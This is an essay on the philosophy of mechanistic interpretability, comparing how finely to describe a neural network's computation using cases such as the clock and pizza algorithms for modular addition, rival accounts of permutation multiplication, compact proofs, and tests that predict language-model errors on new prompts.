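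This excludes the one-step model but leaves most of the range open. Ron McClamrock objected around 1990 that Marr's levels are three questions, which we can ask again about any part of a system. In Llama, for example, the neurons that carry out the step "add the two numbers" have an algorithm of their own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also favours the finest description. It measures how closely the activations an explanation predicts match the network's at each layer, and nothing matches them better than the network itself. They avoid this result only by also requiring that an explanation compress what it explains.

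Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance permits us to drop a distinction that makes no further difference, but doesn't require us to. Woodward also values stability, the extent to which a causal relationship holds when background conditions change. Whether stability favours a fine or a coarse model depends on which conditions we let vary. If someone changes the last two weights of the hand-built network from −0.99 to −0.9, the old unit-level rule for y becomes wrong, but the algorithm still gives the network's answer on every input of 0s and 1s. If instead the weights stay fixed and the inputs can be any real numbers, the algorithm fails on some inputs, while the unit-level rules still hold.

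In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens recommends making the description as coarse as possible. We start with a detailed causal model that entails the event to be explained, and remove or loosen details as long as the model still entails the event. To stop this process from ending in "something happened that led to a yes", Strevens requires that all the ways in which the final model could be true involve similar causal processes. The disjunction "a red target or food or tickling" doesn't meet this requirement.

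It is hard to say which processes are similar. In the hand-built network, the first pair can differ in two ways, and each activates a different unit. Even with real-valued inputs, h1 and h2 are never both above 0, so changing the inputs can't move the network gradually from (1,0) to (0,1) without passing through (0,0), where the pair matches. By this comparison, "the first pair differs" covers two separate processes, and Strevens's requirement would count against B1. But the two processes are connected if we include states that only interventions produce, such as (0.5, 0.5). They are also alike if we compare their effects on the next layer. An interpretability researcher would have to choose one of these comparisons before applying the requirement.

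Angela Potochnik argued in 2010 that no level is best in general, because different research programmes look for different causal patterns. Zhang (2026), in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, takes a similar view of explanations of distributions. For example, labour economists ask how a minimum wage changes the gap between low and middle wages. An account of why each worker earns what they do may be more detailed and still answer a different question. For Zhang, a lower-level account can replace the economists' explanation only if it preserves the contrast they ask about, the relevant feature of the distribution, the range of background conditions and the grain. Similarly, a trace of the activations on one failed question doesn't explain why Llama gets so many month questions wrong when the sum is above 12, because that requires explaining a rate.

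This seems right, but it makes the appropriate level of detail depend on the choice of question. Two researchers may both ask which algorithm a network uses and still disagree about how much detail to include, because the question doesn't specify it. Zhang also accepts that a lower-level model can sometimes meet all the conditions, so the test can prevent careless replacement of a coarse explanation but doesn't establish that the explanation is the right one.

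### Effective information

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a numerical standard in 2013. Effective information measures how much we learn about what a system does next from knowing which state someone has put it in, if that person chooses all its states equally often. In symbols,

EI = I(X; Y), with X set to each of its values with equal probability.

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y. Hoel and colleagues showed that a coarse description can have more effective information than the detailed description it summarises. They call this causal emergence, and regard the level with the most effective information as the most causally effective.

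Noise is one source of the difference. Suppose a system has eight states. From any of the first seven it moves to one of those seven at random, and from the eighth it always returns to the eighth. Its effective information is 0.54 bits. If we merge the first seven states into one, each of the two resulting states always leads to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

A network without noise can show the same effect when several states lead to the same result. Let the second pair in the hand-built network be unequal. Of the first pair's three ordinary hidden states, (0,0) then leads to a no, and (1,0) and (0,1) lead to a yes. If the three states are equally likely, the answer is yes two times in three. The state fixes the answer, so the effective information equals the uncertainty about the answer, which is

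−(1/3)·log₂(1/3) − (2/3)·log₂(2/3) = 0.918 bits.

The algorithm's variable, B1, has only two values, "same" and "different", and each gives a different answer. When the two values are equally likely, B1 carries 1 bit. It therefore has higher effective information than the hidden units it summarises.

However, this ranking scores the two descriptions under different distributions. Setting B1 to each value half the time means using (0,0) half the time and splitting the other half between (1,0) and (0,1). The next table compares the two descriptions under the same distribution in each row. The last row adds the state (1,1), which only an intervention can produce. This state also leads to a yes here, so it counts as "different" under B1.

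| How often each hidden state occurs | Bits from the hidden state | Bits from B1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) equally often | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| (0,0) half the time, the other two a quarter each | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) equally often | 0.811 | 0.811 |

For any given distribution, B1 carries exactly as much information as the hidden state, because the distinctions it drops don't affect the answer. It carries more only if we change the distribution when we change the level. The frequencies in the second row are also the ones that occur when all inputs of 0s and 1s are equally likely, since half of all pairs match, and B1 has no advantage on those inputs. Any distribution over the coarse values corresponds to some distribution over the fine ones, so a coarse variable can't carry more information than the maximum the fine one can carry.

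Joe Dewhurst (2021) argues that effective information supports only epistemic emergence. We may learn more from interventions described at the coarse level, but this doesn't give that level causal powers of its own. The table supports this criticism, since nothing about the network changes from row to row. A researcher who wants only an informative description could accept Dewhurst's conclusion and still use the measure, but would have to justify treating a description's states as equally likely.

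Effective information also doesn't rule out the variable Z, which repeats the answer. If both pairs can vary, Z carries 1 bit about the answer, and so do B1 and B2 together. Hoel and colleagues also use a normalised version, which divides effective information by the most that a description with that many states could carry. By that measure, Z scores 1 and the algorithm's two variables score 0.5.

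### The clock and the pizza

Researchers disagree about how finely to describe the computation in small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one small transformer did such sums. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then found, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that similar networks seemed to use another method. These networks added numbers modulo 59, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 59.

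Both methods begin by placing each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59. A network usually has several such circles with different multiples. In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two points, for which it has to multiply their coordinates together. In the pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The algorithms give each candidate answer c these scores on one circle:

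- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, but the pizza score shrinks when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish them without another circle.

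Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with constant attention to one with ordinary attention, which lets the network adjust how much it draws on each input. Gradient symmetry measures whether small changes to the embeddings of the two numbers, a and b, affect the scores in the same way. They should in the pizza algorithm, but the multiplication in the clock algorithm generally prevents this. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on a − b, as it does in the pizza algorithm.

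| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores on each of the constant-attention network's three main circles, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Other networks seemed to run several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some didn't arrange the numbers in a circle.

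A test that compares only answers could miss the difference between the two algorithms. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, and the line through the midpoint always determines a + b. The clock's angle is therefore a coarser version of the pizza's midpoint that keeps the sum but drops the distance between the numbers. If a researcher swaps the midpoints on all circles at once and looks only at the answers, a clock model fits an accurate pizza network perfectly. But at this level of detail, the shared variable is just the answer, a + b modulo 59.

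Finer interventions distinguish the two networks. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with only one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for particular values of a − b, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The other network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. The clock and the pizza, as defined, are therefore different algorithms, but this doesn't settle whether trained networks divide into these two kinds.

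Later researchers gave both finer and coarser descriptions than this one. Zhong and colleagues had checked, on every input, that the pizza network's neurons turn the midpoint into the doubled angle, but they did not explain how the neurons do so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyzes that step, treating the neurons as together approximating an integral.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a coarser model, the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder picks out a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the number the sets share. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors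 to divide by, so they define approximate cosets, which contain numbers that are close together when one arranges 0 to 58 around a circle in suitable steps. On their account, each neuron responds to an approximate coset that contains the answer, and neurons with different frequencies jointly narrow the answer down.

They tested networks with one to four layers and found that the number of frequencies the networks used grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts for networks with learned embeddings. In many settings, they could also replace neurons with fitted sine waves without losing accuracy. They regard the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can search a graph in the same order using different data structures.

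That comparison is reasonable, but the unified account leaves out how the network combines a with b, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. The account is also easy to satisfy in one respect, because an approximate coset can be anything from three neighbouring numbers to the entire circle. Its prediction about the number of frequencies makes it more specific, since a network could have used far more. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding do use more, with a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number.

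Several of the same researchers have since gone further. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally in these networks at all. They took one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues' collection, grouped its neurons by frequency, and plotted the inputs to each group before the ReLU. The points should form a circle if the attention layer had already added the angles, but in both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do. The researchers also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The distance between the resulting distributions was 0.02 for the two kinds of transformer, and about 0.1 between each of them and a plain network that adds the two embeddings.

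Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the clock's circle can't occur if each neuron's input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, with similarly distributed phases. The proof depends mostly on this assumption, because neurons in a clock network would receive a wave in a + b. The case against the clock therefore depends on how well the assumed form fits the networks, and on the plots. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Zhong and colleagues misdescribed the ordinary-attention network, and a finer or coarser description would not correct the mistake. But anyone who says both networks use the same algorithm must still explain the large gap in gradient symmetry.

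Researchers haven't settled on one description. The overview in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on modular multiplication, cites the clock and the pizza as evidence that several algorithms exist for one task, and also cites the work that unified them.

### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

A similar dispute concerns networks that multiply permutations. A permutation of five objects rearranges them, and multiplying two permutations means applying one after the other. There are 120 permutations of five objects, so a network that learns the whole multiplication table must handle 14,400 pairs.

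*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that such networks use representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the permutations. It is irreducible if we can't break it into smaller representations. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. The clock algorithm is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

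In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. One has a single dimension and records whether an even or odd number of swaps produces a permutation, and the other has four dimensions. When they replaced the network's scores with the part that these two representations explain, the loss on test data fell by 70%.

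Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network works with cosets, such as the set of all permutations that send 1 to 5. A typical neuron adds one number that depends on the left permutation to another that depends on the right. In their example, each number is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the two sum to zero if and only if the product belongs to the neuron's coset. A neuron that fires therefore rules out its coset, and the network identifies the product by combining many neurons.

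Over 99% of the neurons in their networks varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most were almost constant on each coset. Stander and colleagues then tested their account by intervening on 128 networks:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one side | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sides | 100% |
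| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with a lower loss |

The last result fits their account well, since a neuron that responds to both positive and negative sums is better at detecting that the sum isn't 0. They found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the one-dimensional case. They also argued that the two accounts can't be equivalent because there are many more subgroups than irreducible representations.

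### Proof length as a measure of explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to compare such accounts without relying on interventions. By its standard, a good explanation makes possible a short proof that the network is highly accurate. For a small network, running it on every input already proves how accurate it is. Someone who understands the network should be able to find a shorter proof, because the network handles many inputs in the same way. The proof has to allow for the worst possible behavior from any part left unexplained, so gaps in the explanation lower the accuracy that can be proved.

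Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. The table gives results for three of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof strategy | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Treat the paths through the network separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
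| Also use the explanation of what each path does | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

Taking the whole network as its own explanation gives the longest proof and the best guarantee, while an empty explanation needs almost no proof and guarantees nothing. Models in between trade the strength of the guarantee for a shorter proof, as description length trades accuracy for simplicity, so proof length doesn't select a single level of detail. It does let us reject an explanation if another gives a better guarantee with a shorter proof. One weakness is that small errors with no apparent pattern can add up in the worst case, even if they almost cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues found that this can make the guarantee from a short proof worthless.

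In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare accounts of permutation networks. They first looked for structure that earlier researchers had missed. The four-dimensional representation has five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object, and every permutation's matrix rearranges them. Wu and colleagues found that the network assigns neurons to ordered pairs of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. Changing the inputs only rearranges the pairs. The total score of a candidate answer therefore depends only on how the candidate differs from the correct product, and a single run of an idealised network is enough to check all 14,400 inputs. The proof then bounds how far the real network can depart from the idealised one.

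The researchers trained 100 networks. The new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. In many of these, some pairs of vectors were missing or the neurons lacked the shared direction that the account requires. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. The representation account gave no useful guarantee either, because it treats the hidden layer's multiplication as a black box.

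A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because someone else might turn the same idea into a better proof. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account was wrong, and got results in the same direction. Stander and colleagues' results therefore do little to confirm the coset account, though different results could have refuted it.

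Both earlier teams had correctly described single neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that a function on permutations has the form they found if and only if it belongs to one irreducible representation and is constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other, so neither earlier account is a coarser version of the other. The combined account also explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations of these permutations far more often than the other. The common one needs 25 neurons for a complete circuit, while the other needs 100 because its smallest suitable set has ten vectors.

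The accounts conflict over which algorithm the neurons carry out together. Chughtai and colleagues described the hidden layer as multiplying matrices, and Stander and colleagues described it as ruling out cosets. Wu and colleagues gave a more detailed account, which replaces both where it applies.

Later work supports parts of each account. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, under idealised training from a random start, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate where that is different. The neuron's coefficients also reduce to a matrix of rank one. This is close to the form Wu and colleagues observed, but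 the theorem doesn't require a finite set of vectors that the group rearranges. The theorem is about networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of using ReLU, so it doesn't show how the networks in the original dispute combine their neurons.

All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both properties that the earlier groups described, yet the new account explained only about half of these networks. Two networks can therefore fit the same neuron-by-neuron description even though their neurons work together differently. A researcher who described only individual neurons would have classed them as the same.

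## Predicting new behaviour as a test between rival models

Two models of a network can make the same predictions for every input and intervention a researcher has tried but different predictions for others. Geiger and colleagues argue that we should choose between such models by how well they predict new behaviour, because we rarely want to explain only the runs we have already seen. We observe a small sample of what a system does, we may want to know how it will behave after further training, and most tasks extend well beyond the examples in any test.

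### The child and the arrows

Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who succeeds at hierarchical equality with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. We might suppose that the child uses the standard algorithm, in which B2 records whether the second pair matches. Nothing in that algorithm is specific to faces, so if the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect success when arrows replace the faces. A child with a special skill for comparing facial expressions might do equally well on the original trials but fail with arrows. Geiger and colleagues would then say that this child's version of B2 represents, at best, sameness within some limited domain.

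The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good explanation of how a system does a task lets us predict what it will do on new instances.
2. Models that agree on the tested instances can disagree about new ones.
3. If a model's variables are native to how the system works, the system will handle new inputs with the same variables, so the model will keep predicting correctly.
4. If the link between the variables and the system is contrived, we have little reason to expect this.
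5. So success on new inputs is a reason to prefer a model.

Premise 3 is too strong. A child's skill for comparing faces may be entirely native and still not extend to arrows. A model with native variables should extend to whatever inputs the system handles in the same way, but we don't know in advance which inputs those are.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on how the link is contrived. A map that looks up each input in a list has no entry for a new one. But the re-carved model of hierarchical equality uses the formula B2 = same(D1, D2), which works for arrows as well as faces. If a system built this way succeeds with arrows, the standard algorithm predicts its success, and all the matching interventions still agree. So testing on new inputs doesn't rule out this case, which is one of those that made a stricter account of implementation seem necessary.

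Further learning might rule it out. A child with a separate variable for the second pair could presumably improve at the whole task by practising on single pairs, while a child who computes D2 in one step from all four objects might not. But this prediction depends on how the child learns, which neither causal model describes. Geiger and colleagues accept that an explanation of learning has to take the method of learning into account.

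Many other rival models predict the same correct answer on every input. This is true of the two algorithms for exclusive or (XOR), and of the four algorithms for comparing prices. To separate such rivals, a researcher has to intervene inside the network on the new inputs or examine the network's errors. Feucht and colleagues did both to find out how Llama adds months.

### Predicting a language model's mistakes

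In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal variables can predict its mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks: choosing between two names, judging whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following instructions. For each task, they took a high-level model from earlier research and located its variables with DAS. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter to the task but lowered the model's accuracy, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

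Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to check whether the network has computed the variable properly on a new prompt. It copies the variable's value from the network's run on that prompt into runs on several familiar prompts that the network answers correctly. The high-level model predicts the answer each of these runs should then give. The more often the network gives the predicted answer, the higher the method's estimate that the network's answer to the new prompt is right. If the network failed to compute the variable on the new prompt, the copied value should not produce the predicted answers.

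The next table compares this method with two others. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and the other uses a probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. Where a method has several variants, the table shows the best score.

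| Task and change to the prompt | Model's confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Two names, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings tested. The probe scored higher on familiar price questions, at 0.96 against 0.91, but its score fell to 0.63 with the new currency format. This is good evidence that features a network uses remain informative when features that merely correlate with success do not.

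The study by Huang and colleagues gives only indirect evidence about rival algorithms, because it used one high-level model for each task. The model for the exam questions contained little more than their multiple-choice format, yet it predicted the network's mistakes fairly well. So a high-level model can predict mistakes without describing how the network works out an answer.

Huang and colleagues suggest that if two representations of a variable have similar IIA, we might prefer the one that better predicts whether answers are right. I doubt this is a fair way to locate a variable. They found that some representations in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. The researcher may still have located such a variable correctly. If the network usually goes wrong at a later step, even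 a perfect account of an earlier step won't predict its errors.

### Names that the map has not seen

The experiments with reversible neural networks as alignment maps included a more direct test of premise 4. On the task with two names, these maps had fitted an algorithm to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences, so the researchers repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between training and testing.

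When the names were new, even complex maps no longer fitted the algorithm on the untrained model. On the trained model, the reversible maps still fitted perfectly and the linear maps fitted reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had presumably learned something about particular names, which would explain why they still fitted on new sentences with old names. Held-out inputs are a weak test unless they differ from the training inputs in whatever feature the map might be relying on.

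The experiment supports premise 4 for networks that haven't learned the task. It doesn't support allowing only linear maps, since more flexible maps did better on unseen names once the network was trained. It also tested only one algorithm. Reversible maps had fitted both And-Or and And-Or-And to networks built to use only one of them. Testing whether new inputs would reveal the wrong algorithm in those networks would require holding out inputs that differ in a comparable way.

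### When the format changes

A variable can have a real effect that differs between formats. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied this with relations such as "is the opposite of", which a language model can pick up from a few examples in its prompt. Earlier researchers had found that a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) drive performance on such tasks. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a function vector, and adding it to another run can make the model apply the relation there. Many researchers took it to encode the relation itself.

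Opiełka and colleagues tested seven relations in two Llama and two Qwen models, using open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice prompts. They chose one set of heads by causal effect and another by whether the heads' outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. They called the sum of the second set's outputs a concept vector. The five highest-ranked heads of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts.

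They then gave Llama-3.1-70B an English prompt whose examples mixed opposites with French translations, and added vectors for "opposite". For the word "salty", these were the largest effects:

| Format that supplied the vector | Effect of the function vector | Effect of the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| Open-ended French | fragments of French words up 31 and 27 points | "sweet" up 54 points |
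| Multiple choice | an opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

A researcher who used only English prompts to locate a variable called "the relation is opposition" would make a claim that fails for the other formats. The function vector seems to combine the relation with the form of the answer, and a high-level model could include both.

The concept vector generalises better, but that doesn't make it the better account of how the model does the task. When the formats matched, its effects were generally smaller than the function vector's. When Opiełka and colleagues copied activations between formats and measured which heads mattered, they again found the heads behind the function vector. If generalisation were the only criterion, we would prefer a variable that contributes less to the behaviour we set out to explain. They also selected the concept heads for being stable across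 these same formats, which accounts for some of the heads' stability, but the effect on the model's answers is a separate finding.

### Whether failure elsewhere refutes a local claim

One critic of causal abstraction gives an example with restricted inputs. A system has two inputs, x1 and x2. A hidden unit copies x1, the output copies the hidden unit, and x2 has no effect on the output. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, so the only inputs are (0,0) and (1,1). A high-level model has three variables in a chain, each copying the one before, which are matched to x2, the hidden unit and the output. This model agrees with the system on both inputs and under every intervention on the middle variable. But it implies that x2 determines the output, so it predicts 0 on the input (1,0), where the system gives 1.

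The same puzzle arises however many inputs we test, because we can describe another system that behaves identically on all of them and differently on the next one. No finite set of tests can therefore guarantee that a high-level model will hold for every further input. But this matters less when choosing between two models that someone has proposed. A researcher with a copy of the network can set x1 to 1 and x2 to 0, even if that input never occurs naturally, and the result rules out the wrong model. If the network is small, the researcher can try every input. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so some rivals will remain, but the researcher can look for inputs on which the proposed models disagree.

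Restricting the wrong model to inputs where x1 and x2 are equal makes its predictions correct, but it still misdescribes the mechanism, because x2 has no effect on those inputs either. The model's failure on (1,0) therefore showed that it was also wrong about how the network computes its output on (0,0) and (1,1).

A model that makes false predictions about new kinds of input may still be accurate for the original ones. For example, a network may compare faces with one group of units and arrows with another. An accurate account of how it compares faces would then make false predictions if we extended it to arrows.

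Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, give an example in which the pattern of failures shows what went wrong. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R each concern whether two input symbols are equal. DAS found an early location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. They then looked for groups of inputs within which nearly all swaps agreed with this hypothesis, and found two, one where "P and Q" is false and one where it is true.

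When "P and Q" is false, the answer is the same as R. A location that holds only R will therefore look as if it holds the answer. When "P and Q" is true, the answer is always yes, so swaps within that group can't distinguish the two hypotheses either. The hypotheses disagree only about swaps between the groups, and only when R is false in the source:

| Base | Source, with R false | Output if the location holds the answer | Output if it holds R |
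|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q" false | "P and Q" true | yes | no |
| "P and Q" true | "P and Q" false | no | yes |

P, Q and R were each true half the time. If the location held exactly R, these two kinds of swap would make up about 19% of all random swaps, and the answer hypothesis would have an IIA of 0.81, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured. They added "P and Q" to the high-level model as a separate variable and, using DAS, found it almost perfectly at a later position. Classifiers could also predict which group an unseen input belonged to, so the division was not specific to the sample.

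Here, the alternative claim that the location holds R explains both the successes within the groups and the failures between them, which is a reason to revise the original claim everywhere. If no such alternative exists and the variable has no effect on arrows, it is more reasonable to keep the claim about faces and state its limit.

A model can also predict new behaviour correctly and still be wrong. The wrong model in the puzzle predicts every new run as long as x1 and x2 remain equal. The carry variable that researchers constructed in Llama gave the expected answers on new sums, although Llama doesn't seem to need it. More inputs of the same kind wouldn't expose either problem. The new inputs or interventions have to separate the supposed cause from whatever normally accompanies it.

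### What to specify before the test

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should say how far their causal claims extend. A claim should state the exact quantity the researcher wants to know, the kinds of intervention relevant to it, the hypotheses the evidence can't tell apart, and the conditions under which the conclusion should hold in new cases. For example, if changing some activations makes a language model refuse requests in a set of test prompts, the researcher may conclude that this intervention affects refusal under those conditions, but not that it reveals the only mechanism for refusal or that it will work against new attempts to evade it.

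Before comparing rival models, researchers should specify which inputs the models are meant to cover. A test on pairs of arrows could refute the claim "this unit records whether any two objects match", but not the claim "this unit records whether two faces match". If researchers choose between these claims after seeing the results, they can dismiss every failed prediction by saying that the model doesn't cover that input.

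Researchers should choose held-out inputs and interventions on which the rival models disagree. Li and colleagues' two hypotheses make the same predictions for about four in five random swaps, so a fair test would concentrate on the rest and report those results separately. The test should also allow for an outcome that would count against both models. If the network's output matched neither prediction, one model's higher score would not be a reason to accept it.

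A failure is informative only if the network can handle the new inputs at all. A child who can't tell up from down will fail with arrows even if the child has a general variable for sameness. If the child were a network, an interchange intervention could help. We would copy the variable's value from a run with arrows into a run with faces and see whether the answer changes as the general model predicts.

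Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, set such conditions in advance for a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to find the next, previous or mirror-image item in a cycle of 16 numbers, letters or strings of binary digits. Shan measured how the activations differed between two operations on one kind of item, then added that difference to the activations in a run on another kind. For example, adding the difference between asking for the number before 3 and asking for the number after 3 to a run that asks for the letter after i should move the answer from j towards h. The controls included differences for the wrong operation and random changes of the same size.

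Shan fixed 36 candidate transfers, the controls and the standard for success before looking at the confirmation data. Five candidates passed on the construction data and three on the confirmation data, but only one passed on both. Reporting either set alone would have made the results look better. The transfer that passed both changed "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, with one style of prompt. It moved the model 55% of the way to the other operation's answer on average, but the wrong-operation control moved it about 29% of the way, so a large part of the effect was not specific to the operation.

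The other 35 candidates can't all be counted as refutations, because Shan tested a transfer only when the model did both operations accurately on both kinds of item. Only 12 candidates met this requirement in the construction stage and six in the confirmation stage. For the rest, the experiment doesn't show whether the model has a shared variable for the operation.

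## Whether there has to be one right description

Llama-3.1-8B often gets month questions wrong when the month's number and the offset sum to more than 12. Suppose an engineer wants to repair this and has two causal models of the network, both of which have it add the two numbers and then subtract 12 if the sum is over 12. In the early model, the block of neurons in layer 18 does both steps. In the late model, the block only adds, and later layers subtract. If we test the models only by swapping the block's result between month questions, they score the same, because sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September. Both models are also meant to answer the same question, in the same amount of detail.

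An engineer who accepts the early model would retrain the block, while one who accepts the late model would retrain the later layers. The choice matters because the block also does ordinary addition. Retraining it to subtract 12 might improve the answers about months, but it could also make the network answer 2 when asked for 6 + 8. These repairs are hypothetical, but Feucht and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes between the two models. They moved activations from month questions into addition prompts and got answers such as 14, as the late model predicts.

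### A fact about the network

Realists hold that training gives a network a definite organisation, and that a high-level model is right if it describes that organisation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal description of a network's learned structure its "ur-explanation". They defend the idea with the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam used to defend realism about science:

1. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about new phenomena.
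2. This success would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth.
3. So our best theories are probably approximately true, and the things they describe are probably real.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument first to the network and then to a researcher's model of it. A network that generalises well has probably learned something about the real structure of its task. Similarly, a researcher's model is probably close to the ur-explanation if it correctly predicts the network's activations at every layer and those activations behave as representations under intervention.

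They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but the argument doesn't support this. When two models are equally successful, the argument supports both equally. If the two are incompatible, at least one succeeds without being right, which would be a miracle according to the argument.

A better argument for uniqueness is that researchers can intervene on a network in so many ways. If two models predict different outputs for some intervention, a researcher can carry it out, and at most one prediction will be correct. Such models are tied only until someone runs that test. For example, the two placements of OR in the network for exclusive or (XOR) tied on single swaps but predicted different outputs for a double swap. Finding the right test can still be hard. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that there are too many prompts to try, so researchers must rely on finite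 samples of interventions even when they can observe the whole network.

Evidence can fit several incompatible explanations equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) regards this as a normal feature of reasoning from finite evidence, not a failure of method. A realist would say that at most one of the tied models is right and suspend judgement until a further test separates them. All of them could be wrong. For example, two teams gave incompatible accounts of networks that multiply permutations, and a third account later replaced both where it applied.

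Realists have more trouble with models that agree about every intervention, such as the original and re-carved models of hierarchical equality. They can say that these are one model in two notations, so there is nothing to decide, or that one model uses the network's real variables but interventions can't show which.

### Several models for several purposes

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the search for a network's "One True Decomposition". In biology, for example, a neuron's firing can be described as a single step in a mechanism or as a mechanism of its own, in which ion channels open and close, and neither description is more real than the other.

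Williams and colleagues apply this to sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Changing a sparse autoencoder's settings changes how many features it finds and how detailed they are. This is a problem only if there is a single correct set of features to find, though many researchers who see this variation regard it as a problem. Williams and colleagues would judge each set by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts.

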